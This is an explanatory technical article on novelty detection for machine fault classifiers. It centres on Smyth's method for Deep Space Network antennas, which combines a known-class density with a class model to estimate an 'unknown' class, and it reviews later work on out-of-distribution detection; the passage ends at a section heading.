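# Novelty detection for fault classifiers: combining a density model of the inputs with a class model to flag unseen classes

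## Fault classifiers trained on only some of the possible faults

A fault classifier is a program that uses a machine's sensor readings to estimate whether the machine is normal or has one of a list of known faults. Engineers usually train it on recorded examples of each condition. Machines can also develop faults that nobody has recorded, and an ordinary classifier assigns these to one of the conditions it already has. Novelty detection methods are meant to catch such cases. Padhraic Smyth, then at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, described one in *Probabilistic Anomaly Detection in Dynamic Systems* (1993). He paired a classifier with a second model, which estimates how probable the readings themselves are, and added an extra class called "unknown".

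The machines were the antennas of the Deep Space Network, which the laboratory operates to communicate with spacecraft across the solar system. The signals are faint. Smyth and Mellstrom point out in *Fault Diagnosis of Antenna Pointing Systems* (1991) that each Voyager probe transmits with only 20 watts. A dish that drifts off target can permanently lose scientific data. A failing part in the drive that steers the dish shows up only indirectly, as a change in the readings of several sensors. Feedback and non-linear gearing make it slow to trace that change back to the part by hand, so Smyth and Mellstrom trained a classifier on examples instead.

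The two engineers had few examples of faults. They got them by switching faulty components in and out of a research antenna in the Mojave Desert, an expensive procedure that yielded data on three faults. According to a later report by Smyth and Mellstrom (1993), *Failure Monitoring in Dynamic Systems*, operational demands ruled out even that on the network's largest dishes, which are 70 metres across. Smyth put the number of possible faults in the thousands, each very unlikely by itself. But if an antenna had 2,000 independent ways to fail, each with a 1 in 10,000 chance in a given month, the chance of at least one failure that month would be 18%.

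A known class is a condition with training data, and an unseen class is a condition that can occur in use but has no training data. The antennas had four known classes (normal and three faults) and an unknown number of unseen ones. Industry still has the same problem. Li, Atoui and Li (2025) note in *Open-Set Fault Diagnosis in Multimode Processes via Fine-Grained Deep Feature Representation* that historical plant data usually lack some fault types, especially rare ones.

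### From sensor readings to probabilities

The antenna's sensors measured motor current, rotation speed, position and so on, 50 times a second. The monitoring software cut this stream into four-second windows of 200 readings and boiled each window down to a short list of numbers, the feature vector. The version in Smyth and Mellstrom's 1993 report has three numbers, all from the motor current. One is the standard deviation, which measures how much the current fluctuates. The other two are the weights of an autoregressive model, which predicts each reading from the two before it:

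$$y_t \approx \phi_1 y_{t-1} + \phi_2 y_{t-2}$$

The weights $\phi_1$ and $\phi_2$ capture the pattern of the fluctuations over time, which a fault can change without changing their size. Later steps cannot recover information that the features leave out. If two conditions produce the same distribution of features in a window, no classifier can distinguish them using that window alone. Smyth (1995) explains this limit in the patent *Hidden Markov Models for Fault Detection in Dynamic Systems*.

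An invented example with a single feature can introduce the probability terms. Let $x$ be the noise level of a tachometer, which measures rotation speed, and let the two known classes be normal and noisy tachometer. Suppose that $x$ follows a bell-shaped (Gaussian) curve in each class, with a mean of 1 for normal and 3 for the fault, and a standard deviation of 1 for both.

The height of such a curve is a probability density, written $p(x \mid \text{class})$. A continuous quantity has zero probability of taking any one exact value, so a density gives probability per unit of $x$, and the area under the curve between two values is the probability that $x$ falls between them. The prior probability of a class is its probability before anyone looks at $x$. Its posterior probability, $p(\text{class} \mid x)$, takes the reading into account. Bayes' rule connects the three:

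$$p(\text{class } i \mid x) = \frac{p(x \mid \text{class } i)\; p(\text{class } i)}{\sum_j p(x \mid \text{class } j)\; p(\text{class } j)}$$

At $x = 3$ the density is 0.399 under the fault and 0.054 under normal. With equal priors, the posterior probability of the fault is 88%. If only one window in a hundred comes from a noisy tachometer, that probability falls to 7%.

### Learning the boundary or learning the data

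A generative classifier learns the density of the inputs in each class, then uses Bayes' rule to calculate the posterior probabilities of the classes. A discriminative classifier learns these probabilities directly, without modelling the densities, which amounts to learning the boundaries between classes. Most neural network classifiers are discriminative, including the one used on the antennas. In a monitoring system, the discriminative classifier is the class model.

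Ng and Jordan, in *On Discriminative vs. Generative Classifiers* (2001), compared how much data two related classifiers need. Logistic regression, which is discriminative, computes a weighted sum of the inputs. Naive Bayes, its generative counterpart, treats the inputs as independent of each other within each class, so it has to estimate only one simple curve per input and class. With unlimited data, logistic regression does at least as well as naive Bayes. But it may need a number of examples proportional to the number of inputs, $n$, to get near its final error, whereas naive Bayes can get near its own with a number proportional to $\log n$, provided that enough of the inputs carry information about the class. Naive Bayes can therefore be more accurate on small training sets and less accurate on large ones, a pattern that their experiments on fifteen data sets supported. Zheng, Wu and colleagues,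 in *Revisiting Discriminative vs. Generative Classifiers* (2023), extended the result to more than two classes and found that naive Bayes also needed fewer examples to get near its final error when the inputs were features from modern image networks.

Smyth held nearly the opposite view, that generative models use data less efficiently and scale poorly as the number of inputs grows. The two positions are compatible because naive Bayes learns quickly by assuming the inputs are independent within each class. A density model that has to represent how the inputs vary together needs far more examples, partly because it also has to model irrelevant inputs, which a discriminative model can learn to ignore.

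Naive Bayes's assumption that features are independent within each class is risky for novelty detection. Ng and Jordan measured classification error, and a crude density can still put the boundary between two classes in roughly the right place. Suppose two sensors on the same shaft always rise and fall together in training. A monitor should flag a window in which one rises while the other falls, but naive Bayes gives that window an ordinary density because each reading is ordinary on its own.

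### Why the outputs leave no room for "none of these"

The antenna classifier relied on two assumptions: only one of its listed conditions holds at a time, and the list is complete. Smyth's patent justifies the first on the ground that two independent faults will almost never start within the same short interval. The second assumption fails, yet the classifier's output is calculated as if the list were complete.

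A neural network typically computes a score for each class and turns the scores into probabilities with the softmax function. For two classes with scores $z_1$ and $z_2$,

$$p_1 = \frac{e^{z_1}}{e^{z_1} + e^{z_2}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(z_1 - z_2)}}, \qquad p_2 = 1 - p_1$$

The output depends only on the difference between the scores. Scores of 5 and 2 give the first class 95%, and so do scores of −50 and −53. Equal scores give each class 50%, whether the input fits both classes equally well or equally badly. The antenna network used a different output function, but Smyth rescaled its outputs to sum to one, which had the same consequence.

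In the tachometer example, the two bell curves with equal priors give the fault a score advantage of $2(x - 2)$. The table applies this rule up to a noise level far beyond either class.

| Noise level $x$ | Probability of normal | Probability of noisy tachometer | Density of $x$ over both known classes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 88% | 12% | 0.23 |
| 2 | 50% | 50% | 0.24 |
| 3 | 12% | 88% | 0.23 |
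| 10 | 0.00001% | 99.99999% | 0.000000000005 |

A reading of 10 lies seven standard deviations from the centre of the nearer class, yet the classifier labels it with a higher probability than a typical example of the fault. A generative classifier with the same two curves returns exactly the same percentages, but it first computes the denominator of Bayes' rule, shown in the last column. This denominator is the known-class density, and Smyth's method uses it to decide how much probability to give the "unknown" class.

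Larger networks extrapolate similarly. *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) proves this for networks of ReLU units, which output zero for a negative input and pass a positive one through unchanged. Such a network is piecewise linear, and its outermost linear regions extend to infinity. As an input moves away from the origin in almost any direction, one class's score eventually exceeds the others by a margin that grows without limit, so its probability tends to 100%. Rescaling the outputs afterwards does not prevent this, but adding an extra class can. *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* (2023) proves that a suitably built extra class receives a higher probability than the original classes far from the data.

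The theorem by Hein and colleagues assumes inputs that can grow without bound, but pixel values and most sensor readings are bounded. Networks can still be overconfident on bounded inputs. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, fed random noise to a network trained on handwritten digits, and the network gave its top class an average probability of 91%. Smyth and Mellstrom left one condition out of training on antenna data and found that their network's "normal" response was stronger for that condition than for the normal training data.

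### Measuring how well a detector works

A novelty detector gives each input a novelty score and flags the input if the score exceeds a threshold. The detection rate is the share of inputs from unseen classes that it flags, and the false alarm rate is the share of inputs from known classes that it flags. Lowering the threshold raises both. The antenna software produced a verdict every four seconds, or 900 an hour, so a false alarm rate of 5% would mean 45 false alarms an hour without smoothing over time.

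Researchers mostly use the AUROC to compare detectors without choosing a threshold. It is the area under the curve that plots detection rate against false alarm rate as the threshold varies. It equals the probability that a random unseen-class input gets a higher novelty score than a random known-class input, with ties counted as half. An AUROC of 0.5 is chance level, and 1 means that every unseen-class input scores higher than every known-class input.

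Softmax confidence is more useful by this measure than the 91% suggests. Hendrycks and Gimpel treated low confidence as the sign of novelty and got an AUROC of 0.90 for noise against digits, because the classifier was usually even more confident about real digits. A confidence of 91% is therefore weak evidence about familiarity by itself, but it is informative when compared with the usual confidence for known classes. Even that comparison fails when an unseen class lies beyond a known one, like the reading of 10 in the table.

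A detector can have a good AUROC and still miss many inputs from unseen classes. Humblot-Renaux, Escalera and Moeslund (2023), in *Beyond AUROC & co. for evaluating out-of-distribution detection performance*, tested ODIN, a detector based on adjusted softmax confidence, with a network trained on ten classes of small photographs. Its AUROC for detecting pictures of house numbers was 0.899. At a threshold that gave a 5% false alarm rate, it missed 50.9% of these pictures but only 4.3% of the images from another collection, Tiny ImageNet. The detection rate therefore depends on which unseen classes are in the test, and nobody can measure it in advance for the faults that will actually occur. Measuring the false alarm rate requires only data from known classes.

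Papers also disagree about which group counts as "positive", as Humblot-Renaux and colleagues complain. *In or Out?* (2023), for example, uses "false positive rate" to mean the share of novel inputs that the detector accepts when its threshold is set to accept 95% of familiar ones. In the terms used here, that is one minus the detection rate at a false alarm rate of 5%.

### Names for the problem

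Several research fields work on this problem under different names, which Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2021) try to sort out in *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection*. Novelty detection flags inputs that belong to none of the training classes and need not tell those classes apart. Open-set recognition must flag the unseen classes and also classify the known ones correctly. Out-of-distribution detection aims to flag inputs from a different distribution than the training data. For classifiers, this nearly always means new classes, so in practice it tackles the same problem as open-set recognition. Fault monitoring needs open-set recognition because a repair crew wants to know which fault occurred whenever it is a known one.

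Withholding a verdict on an ambiguous input is a separate, older problem. *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) traces classifiers that may abstain back to work from 1970. It distinguishes ambiguity rejection, for inputs where the model cannot reliably choose an answer (because the classes overlap, for instance), from novelty rejection, for inputs too unlike anything in the training data. A rule that withholds the verdict whenever the top probability is below 80% rejects ambiguous inputs but can fail completely to reject novel ones. In the tachometer example, it rejects the reading of 2, which is ordinary, and accepts the reading of 10.

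## Combining the two models with Bayes' rule

Smyth's method first uses the known-class density to calculate the probability that the machine is in an unlisted condition. It then uses the class model to divide the remaining probability among the listed conditions.

Smyth credits the idea of pairing the two kinds of model to R. P. Lippmann, who worked on neural networks at MIT's Lincoln Laboratory. In 1991 Smyth and Mellstrom had mentioned such hybrids as work in progress. Their February 1993 report also includes the formula, as a proposal they had not yet tested.

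### Deriving the two equations

Let $K$ mean that the machine is in one of its known classes, and $U$ that it is in the unknown state, a single extra class that stands for all the unseen ones. Before looking at the features $x$, the designer assigns a prior probability $\pi$ to $U$ and $1-\pi$ to $K$. The designer also needs the known-class density $p(x \mid K)$, which is fitted to the training data, and the unseen-class density $p(x \mid U)$, which has to be specified another way because there are no data from unseen classes.

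Windows from unseen classes contribute $\pi\, p(x \mid U)$ to the overall density at $x$, and windows from known classes contribute $(1-\pi)\, p(x \mid K)$. The posterior probability of the unknown state is its share of the total:

$$p(U \mid x) = \frac{\pi\, p(x \mid U)}{\pi\, p(x \mid U) + (1-\pi)\, p(x \mid K)}$$

A window can belong to known class $i$ only if it belongs to $K$ at all. By the product rule of probability,

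$$p(i \mid x) = p(i \mid x, K)\; p(K \mid x) = p(i \mid x, K)\,\bigl[1 - p(U \mid x)\bigr]$$

The factor $p(i \mid x, K)$ is the output of the class model. The model's list of classes is complete within $K$, so its probabilities are correct there. They sum to one before the multiplication and to $1 - p(U \mid x)$ after it. Adding the probability of the unknown state, $p(U \mid x)$, brings the total back to one.

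Both equations are exact, so any error in the hybrid model's output comes from the densities, the prior or the class model's probabilities.

A density model for each known class would have been enough both to classify known faults and to flag unseen classes, and the experiments in the February 1993 report used only such models. Smyth and Mellstrom added a discriminative classifier because density models may be worse at telling the known faults apart. They also pointed out that the classifier does not help detect unseen classes. The class model does not appear in the first equation, so a hybrid's novelty detection depends only on its density models.

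This division of labour lets the density model be simpler, because it can pool all the known classes and ignore their labels. In Smyth's tests it also used only two of the classifier's twelve features, which is a shortcut in the derivation. The first equation then gives the probability of the unknown state given those two features, and using that result in the second equation is correct only if the other ten add no information about whether the class is known. The density model would not detect a fault that changed only those ten.

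Dividing $p(U \mid x)$ by $p(K \mid x)$ gives a form that is easier to reason with:

$$\frac{p(U \mid x)}{p(K \mid x)} = \frac{\pi}{1-\pi} \times \frac{p(x \mid U)}{p(x \mid K)}$$

The odds of an unseen class are the prior odds multiplied by a ratio of densities. By the Neyman–Pearson lemma (1933), flagging the inputs with the highest ratio gives the highest possible detection rate at every false alarm rate. *Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty* (Paplhám, Waegeman and colleagues, 2026) adds that the ratio is still the best score whether the designer caps one kind of error or assigns a penalty to both, and that only the threshold changes. This guarantee requires the unseen-class density in the ratio to be the true distribution of the unseen faults, a condition that fault monitoring cannot meet.

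### A worked example

Suppose the class model gives fault A a probability of 0.90, the unseen-class density is 0.05 at the observed features, and the prior probability of an unseen class is 0.02. The table shows the result for three values of the known-class density.

| Known-class density | Unknown | Fault A | All other known classes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 0.05% | 90.0% | 10.0% |
| 0.002 | 34% | 60% | 6.6% |
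| 0.00001 | 99% | 0.9% | 0.1% |

In the middle row, the unknown state contributes 0.02 × 0.05 = 0.001 and the known classes contribute 0.98 × 0.002 = 0.00196. The unknown state therefore gets 0.001 / 0.00296, or 34%. Fault A gets 90% of the remaining 66%.

The prior odds are 49 to 1 in favor of the known classes. At a known-class density of 0.002, the unseen-class density is only 25 times higher, so the known classes remain more probable. At 0.00001, it is 5,000 times higher, and the unknown state is much more probable. In every row, Fault A is nine times as probable as the other known classes combined, because the second equation scales all the known classes by the same factor.

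Suppose the class model is undecided in the middle row and gives two faults 50% each. The probability of the unknown state stays at 34%, but each fault drops to 33%. A monitor that reports the most probable label would switch from "fault A" to "unknown", although the evidence for an unseen class has not changed. To flag novelty alone, the monitor should compare $p(U \mid x)$ with a threshold.

### Getting the class frequencies right

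The formula works only if the class model's outputs are real probabilities. Richard and Lippmann (1991), in *Neural Network Classifiers Estimate Bayesian a posteriori Probabilities*, gave short proofs that a network's error is smallest when its outputs are these probabilities. In the squared-error case, the training target for a class is 1 if the example belongs to it and 0 if not. For many examples with the same features, the single output with the smallest average squared error is the mean of their targets, which is the fraction that belong to the class.

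This result assumes unlimited data and a large enough network. In Richard and Lippmann's simulations, which had only one input feature, accuracy dropped when they cut the training set from 4,000 examples per class to 1,000. The 1991 antenna network had twelve features and 450 training windows in total. Richard and Lippmann suggest a quick check, in which the average of each output over the training data should equal the frequency of its class.

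Even perfect outputs are probabilities for the mix of classes in the training set. The known-class density contains the same mix, since it is an average of the class densities weighted by the class frequencies:

$$p(x \mid K) = \sum_j p(x \mid j)\; p(j \mid K)$$

Simulated faults distort both models, because the engineers decide how long to leave a faulty component in the loop, regardless of how often that component fails. In the recordings for the February 1993 report, the antenna was faulty for about 20 minutes out of 30. If both models are built from the same recordings, they will at least be consistent with each other, but both will be wrong for an antenna in service.

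Richard and Lippmann's remedy for the class model is to divide each output by the frequency of its class in training and multiply by the correct frequency. Saerens, Latinne and Decaestecker, in *Adjusting the Outputs of a Classifier to New a Priori Probabilities*, derive the full version, which also rescales the results to sum to one. Let $p_t$ denote probabilities and densities under the training mix, and let $w_j = p(j \mid K)/p_t(j)$ be the correction for class $j$. Then

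$$p(i \mid x, K) = \frac{w_i\, p_t(i \mid x)}{R(x)}, \qquad R(x) = \sum_j w_j\, p_t(j \mid x)$$

For an ordinary classifier $R(x)$ is just a scaling factor. A hybrid model needs it a second time. Provided that each class's own density is the same in service as in training, Bayes' rule gives $p(x \mid j) = p_t(j \mid x)\,p_t(x)/p_t(j)$. Putting this into the weighted average above gives

$$p(x \mid K) = R(x)\; p_t(x)$$

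so the same factor corrects the pooled density.

The effect can be large. For example, we can use the middle row of the earlier table again, with fault A and normal as the only known classes. If the training set had equal numbers of each, but in service 99% of the windows from known classes are normal, the correction $w$ is 0.01/0.5 = 0.02 for fault A and 0.99/0.5 = 1.98 for normal. Then $R(x)$ = 0.90 × 0.02 + 0.10 × 1.98 = 0.216.

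| What the designer corrects | Unknown | Fault A | Normal |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | 33.8% | 59.6% | 6.6% |
| Class model only | 33.8% | 5.5% | 60.7% |
| Class model and density | 70.3% | 2.5% | 27.3% |

Correcting only the class model for the class frequencies in service produces a confident "normal". But most of the known-class density at this point came from examples of fault A, which made up half of the training set and are rare in service. Known classes therefore produce such windows about a fifth as often in service as in the training data. Correcting the density for this makes an unseen class the best explanation.

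In 1991 Smyth and Mellstrom's antenna software already corrected the network's outputs by dividing them by the class probabilities before passing them to a model of how faults persist over time. Smyth fitted the pooled density to all the training data regardless of label and did not describe a matching correction for it. A designer can avoid needing one by fitting a separate density to each known class and weighting these densities by the correct class frequencies.

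Those frequencies can come from records that contain no sensor data. Richard and Lippmann give the example of health statistics for a medical classifier, and maintenance logs could serve the same purpose for a machine. Where no records exist, Saerens and colleagues estimate the frequencies from unlabelled new data. Their procedure corrects the classifier's outputs using a first guess at the frequencies, averages the corrected outputs to get a better guess, and repeats until the estimates stop changing. They tested it on an artificial two-class problem, using a network trained on equal numbers of both classes. When one class made up 10% of the new data, the procedure estimated 14.7% and raised accuracy from 90.1% to 93.6%, close to the 94.0% achieved with the true frequencies.

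However, this procedure is a poor fit for fault monitoring. An error of almost five percentage points is far too large for faults that occupy one window in a thousand. The procedure also assumes that every new window belongs to a known class, so it would count windows from unseen faults towards the frequencies of the known ones.

### Why a density threshold assumes a uniform unseen class

A designer who doesn't want to specify an unseen-class density can instead flag every input whose known-class density falls below a threshold. Smyth considered this alternative and objected that someone still has to choose the threshold. He suggested viewing the unseen-class density as a way to set the threshold automatically.

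The link is easy to show when the unseen-class density is uniform, with the same height $u$ everywhere in the allowed range of features. The posterior probability of the unknown state then exceeds one half exactly when

$$p(x \mid K) < \frac{\pi\, u}{1-\pi}$$

With $u$ = 0.05 and $\pi$ = 0.02, the threshold is about 0.001. In the tachometer example, where 0.05 would be the height of a uniform density over readings from 0 to 20, this threshold flags every reading above about 6.25. Flagging at a posterior probability $t$ other than one half multiplies the threshold by $(1-t)/t$. The settings $\pi$, $u$ and $t$ therefore affect which windows the monitor flags only through the threshold. Smyth and Mellstrom noticed that narrowing the range of allowed feature values raises $u$, which leads to more detections but also more false alarms.

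Conversely, anyone who applies a threshold to a density is treating unseen classes as uniform, even if they don't intend to. Steinwart, Hush and Scovel proved a general version of this in *Density Level Detection is Classification*. They considered a classifier trained to separate real data from samples of a reference distribution, mixed in proportions $s$ and $1-s$. The best possible classifier accepts exactly those inputs whose density relative to the reference exceeds $(1-s)/s$. With a uniform reference and $s = 1-\pi$, this is the threshold above.

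They used the result to build a detector for unusual network traffic. It learned to separate 16 months of hourly measurements on one computer from uniform random points, and it beat a standard method that used only the real data. But both methods were scored on their error in separating traffic from uniform points, which doesn't show how well either would catch an intruder.

Bitterwolf, Meinke and colleagues (2022), in *Breaking Down Out-of-Distribution Detection*, prove the same link for rankings. Two scores give the same AUROC on all possible data if one is a strictly increasing function of the other. Scale the features so that each runs from 0 to 1, which makes the uniform density equal to 1 everywhere. The probability that an input is real data rather than uniform noise is then

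$$\frac{p(x \mid K)}{p(x \mid K) + \lambda}, \qquad \lambda = \frac{\pi}{1-\pi}$$

This rises whenever $p(x \mid K)$ rises, so it ranks inputs as the density does. Bitterwolf and colleagues think this explains why density models are bad at detecting unfamiliar photographs. Uniform pixel noise looks like television static, and learning to tell cats from static helps little in telling cats from lorries. The assumption that unfamiliar inputs are uniformly distributed is less implausible when the inputs are two or three well-chosen features of a motor current.

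Järve, Haavel and Kull (2025), in *Probability Density from Latent Diffusion Models for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, see the same result as a reason for optimism. If the novel class is uniform, the best decision is a threshold on the density of the known data, a rule they trace to Bishop's *Novelty Detection and Neural Network Validation* (1994). They add that ranking by this density then gives the highest possible AUROC. So they looked for features in which uniformity might be a better approximation, and fitted a density to the internal features of an image classifier instead of to the pixels. With CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, as the known data, the AUROC for detecting photographs from the hundred classes of CIFAR-100 was 0.87, and with the roles swapped it was 0.73. They suspect that some change of features can always make the unseen data uniform,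 but they do not prove this, and the hard part is finding the right change without examples of the unseen data.

Whether a density is uniform depends on the choice of features. Suppose one engineer records the standard deviation $\sigma$ of a current and spreads the unseen-class density evenly from 0 to 1 volt. A colleague records the variance, $\sigma^2$, and spreads the density evenly from 0 to 1. In terms of $\sigma$, the colleague's density is $2\sigma$. For a window with a standard deviation of 0.02 volts, that density is 0.04, while the first engineer's is 1, so the colleague's monitor gives the unknown state odds 25 times lower.

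Le Lan and Dinh (2020) give an extreme case of this in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*. With a single feature, replacing every reading with its percentile among the known data loses no information, but it makes the known-class density flat, so no threshold on that density can separate one reading from another. Their objection to thresholds applies even when the density model is flawless.

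Smyth's formula handles a change of features better. The change multiplies both densities at a point by the same factor, which cancels in the ratio, so the answer stays the same as long as the designer converts the unseen-class density along with the known one. Stating the unseen-class density openly lets other engineers examine and dispute it, though it may still be wrong.

### Training an extra class on examples

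Smyth wrote down a formula for the density of the unseen class. Most later work in machine learning instead collects example inputs that belong to none of the known classes and uses them to represent unseen classes. The simplest way to use these examples is to train the classifier with one extra class for them, usually called a background class.

Bitterwolf and colleagues work out what such a classifier learns if training succeeds perfectly. The best outputs are the posterior probabilities, so the background class gets $p(U \mid x)$, which depends on the stand-ins' density $p(x \mid U)$ and their share $\pi$ of the training data. Known class $i$ gets $p(i \mid x, K)\,[1 - p(U \mid x)]$. These are Smyth's two equations, but here a single network learns both parts without anyone fitting a density.

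There are two obvious ways to turn these outputs into a score for familiarity, where a low value means novel. One is the total probability of the known classes:

$$s_1(x) = 1 - p(U \mid x) = p(K \mid x)$$

The other is the probability of the top known class. Writing $c(x)$ for the class model's highest probability, $\max_i p(i \mid x, K)$,

$$s_2(x) = p(K \mid x)\; c(x)$$

A third score comes from outlier exposure, a popular method that adds no extra class. It trains an ordinary classifier with $m$ classes and demands a probability of $1/m$ for every class on the stand-ins. At a given $x$, a share $p(K \mid x)$ of the training examples have real labels and the rest have this even target. The best output is again the average of the targets, so the top class gets

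$$s_3(x) = p(K \mid x)\; c(x) + \bigl[1 - p(K \mid x)\bigr]\frac{1}{m} = p(K \mid x)\left[c(x) - \frac{1}{m}\right] + \frac{1}{m}$$

Only $s_1$ ranks inputs by the ratio of densities, so it is the best score if the unseen faults resemble the stand-ins. The other two also penalise inputs on which the class model is undecided, $s_3$ more heavily than $s_2$. For example, a monitor with four known classes might receive two windows. One lies where two of the classes overlap, with $p(K \mid x)$ = 0.95 and $c(x)$ = 0.50. The other looks odd, with $p(K \mid x)$ = 0.50 and $c(x)$ = 0.90. The overlapping window scores 0.95, 0.475 and 0.49 on $s_1$, $s_2$ and $s_3$, and the odd one scores 0.50, 0.45 and 0.58. Both $s_1$ and $s_2$ rank the odd window as more novel, but $s_3$ ranks the overlapping window as more novel, even though it is probably an ordinary window from a known class.

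$s_2$ and $s_3$ did well in the 2022 experiments, although this theory suggests they are mistakes. Bitterwolf and colleagues trained image classifiers with photographs from OpenImages, a large general collection, as the stand-ins, then tested the classifiers on seven other kinds of image. The table gives the share of novel images that each method missed at a false alarm rate of 5%, with the ten classes of CIFAR-10 as the known classes.

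| Novel images | Plain classifier | Background class, $s_1$ | Background class, $s_2$ | Outlier exposure ($s_3$) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenImages (photographs not used in training) | 63.7% | 0.05% | 1.7% | 3.5% |
| House numbers | 47.9% | 2.4% | 7.5% | 9.6% |
| CIFAR-100 | 60.4% | 72.0% | 55.2% | 54.1% |
| Mean of the seven test collections | 53.0% | 18.8% | 16.5% | 15.2% |

When the novel images came from the same collection as the stand-ins, $s_1$ was almost perfect, as the theory predicts. On CIFAR-100, whose photographs look much like the known ones, it missed more novel images than a plain classifier trained without outliers. There, the class model's uncertainty also helped to identify them. With CIFAR-100 as the known data, the comparison was reversed, with averages of 31.1% for $s_1$, 33.3% for $s_2$ and 35.0% for outlier exposure. Bitterwolf and colleagues regard the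 differences as minor and recommend $s_2$ as the safest choice when nobody knows what the novel inputs will look like.

The choice of score also depends on what a repair crew uses the flag for. A score that finds unseen classes may not be good at finding inputs the classifier handles badly. Paplhám and colleagues compared fourteen methods on both tasks, measuring how far each classifier's predictions fell short of the best possible ones on images that many people had labelled. The methods' rankings on the two tasks were largely different.

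The 2022 experiments are also evidence against training the two models separately, as Smyth did. Bitterwolf and colleagues trained one network to classify the known images and another to tell known images from stand-ins, then combined them using $s_3$. With CIFAR-10 as the known data, this pair missed 21.4% of novel images on average, while a single network trained on both tasks missed 16.1%. With CIFAR-100 the gap was wider, 41.9% against 33.1%. Training on both tasks mostly improved the detector, which apparently learns more useful features when it also has to learn the classes. A density model that ignores the labels, like the one used on the antennas, doesn't get this benefit.

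### Estimating the ratio directly

Since the formula needs only the ratio of the two densities, a designer with stand-ins can skip the densities altogether. Train a classifier on equal numbers of known examples and stand-ins, and let $q(x)$ be its probability for the stand-ins. Then

$$\frac{p(x \mid U)}{p(x \mid K)} = \frac{q(x)}{1 - q(x)}$$

*Uncertainty-Aware Likelihood Ratio Estimation for Pixel-Wise Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) applies this method to every pixel of an image. *One-Step Score-Based Density Ratio Estimation* (2026) describes another direct estimate. It compares CIFAR images with 300,000 general photographs and needs only one pass through the network per image.

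These ratios can go into the odds form of Bayes' rule, together with a realistic prior. People who train a background class easily forget to apply this prior. Bitterwolf and colleagues gave known images and stand-ins equal weight in training, which amounts to a prior of 50%. If such a network gives the background class 90% for some window, the ratio is 0.90/0.10 = 9, and with a prior of 2% the probability of an unseen class is only 16%. The error does not affect the AUROC of $s_1$, because changing the prior does not change its ranking. It does change the ranking by $s_2$. As the prior shrinks, $p(K \mid x)$ approaches 1 for all but the strangest inputs, and $s_2$ approaches the plain classifier's confidence.

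## Modelling the density of data from known classes

The density model for the known classes has to be accurate where the density is low, but a training set has few examples there. The tachometer monitor, for instance, flagged readings above about 6.25. A noisy tachometer produces such a reading only about once in 1,700 windows, so a training set of a few hundred windows would probably contain none. The estimate in that region therefore depends mostly on the shape the density model assumes.

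### Gaussian mixtures and kernel estimates

In *Validation and Verification of Embedded Neural Systems*, Fischer (1997) reviewed the main ways to model this density on behalf of Lloyd's Register, a company that certifies ships and industrial systems. The method that takes the least computation is to assume a fixed shape, such as a single Gaussian, and fit its mean and variance. However, the true density may have a different shape. For example, if normal windows and fault windows form two clusters, a single Gaussian can peak in the gap between them.

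A kernel density estimate assumes no overall shape. It places a small bell curve on every training example and averages the curves. With $n$ examples $x_i$, $d$ features and a width $h$,

$$\hat p(x \mid K) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{1}{(2\pi h^2)^{d/2}} \exp\left(-\frac{\lVert x - x_i\rVert^2}{2h^2}\right)$$

The choice of $h$ matters most far from the data. Suppose there is one feature and every training example lies 3 units from a new reading. The estimated density at the reading is 0.004 with $h = 1$ and 0.00000001 with $h = 0.5$. The tachometer monitor's threshold was about 0.001, so it would accept the reading with $h = 1$ and flag it with $h = 0.5$.

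A Gaussian mixture is a compromise between the two. It adds up a modest number $M$ of Gaussians:

$$p(x \mid K) = \sum_{k=1}^{M} \alpha_k\, \frac{1}{(2\pi)^{d/2}\lvert\Sigma_k\rvert^{1/2}} \exp\left(-\tfrac{1}{2}(x-\mu_k)^\top \Sigma_k^{-1}(x-\mu_k)\right)$$

Each Gaussian has a weight $\alpha_k$, a centre $\mu_k$ and a covariance matrix $\Sigma_k$, which describes how much each feature varies and how the features vary together. The weights sum to one. The Gaussians do not have to correspond to the classes, and modelling one class may take several Gaussians.

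The usual fitting procedure, expectation-maximisation, alternates between calculating the probability that each Gaussian produced each training example and resetting every Gaussian's weight, centre and covariance to fit the examples, counting each example in proportion to that probability. Repeating these steps never lowers the model's density for the training data. However, a Gaussian can shrink onto a single example, making its density there grow without limit, so software normally enforces a minimum variance.

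Smyth considered both a kernel estimate and a Gaussian mixture, and used the mixture because it was simpler to implement. A kernel estimate has to store the whole training set and compare each new window with all of it. With a mixture, the designer has to choose the number of Gaussians. *A Probabilistic Resource Allocating Network for Novelty Detection* describes a mixture that adds Gaussians as it trains on normal data. It uses the same threshold in training and in screening new data, so there are fewer thresholds to set by hand.

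### Why the density model gets fewer features

Kernel estimates need far more data as the number of features rises. For a smooth density and the best choice of $h$, their average squared error shrinks in proportion to $n^{-4/(4+d)}$. Cutting the error to a tenth takes about 32 times as much data with two features and 10,000 times as much with twelve.

A mixture reduces this problem by making stronger assumptions, but it still has more parameters to estimate as the number of features grows. Each Gaussian has two means and three covariance terms with two features, and 12 means and 78 covariance terms with twelve. A mixture of ten Gaussians therefore goes from 59 free parameters to 909, while the 1991 antenna network had only 450 training windows.

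Extra features can make faults harder to detect even when the density model is perfect. Suppose the known data follow a single Gaussian with independent features, and a fault shifts one feature by four standard deviations. At a false alarm rate of 5%, a density threshold detects 96% of these faults with two features, including the one that shifts. With twelve features it detects 76%, and with 512 only 13%, because ordinary variation in the other features hides the shift.

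But if the density model omits the shifted feature, it detects 5% of the faults, the same as its false alarm rate. Smyth kept the two features that seemed most sensitive to changes in the system. Engineers can judge sensitivity only from changes they have seen or can predict, and an unseen fault may affect other features. Smyth suggested projection pursuit as a less ad hoc method, but had not tried it. It searches for combinations of features that reveal structure in the data, so all twelve features could contribute to a two-dimensional density. The projection would still discard ten directions, so the model could miss a fault that shifts the data only in those directions.

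### Bishop's test on oil pipelines

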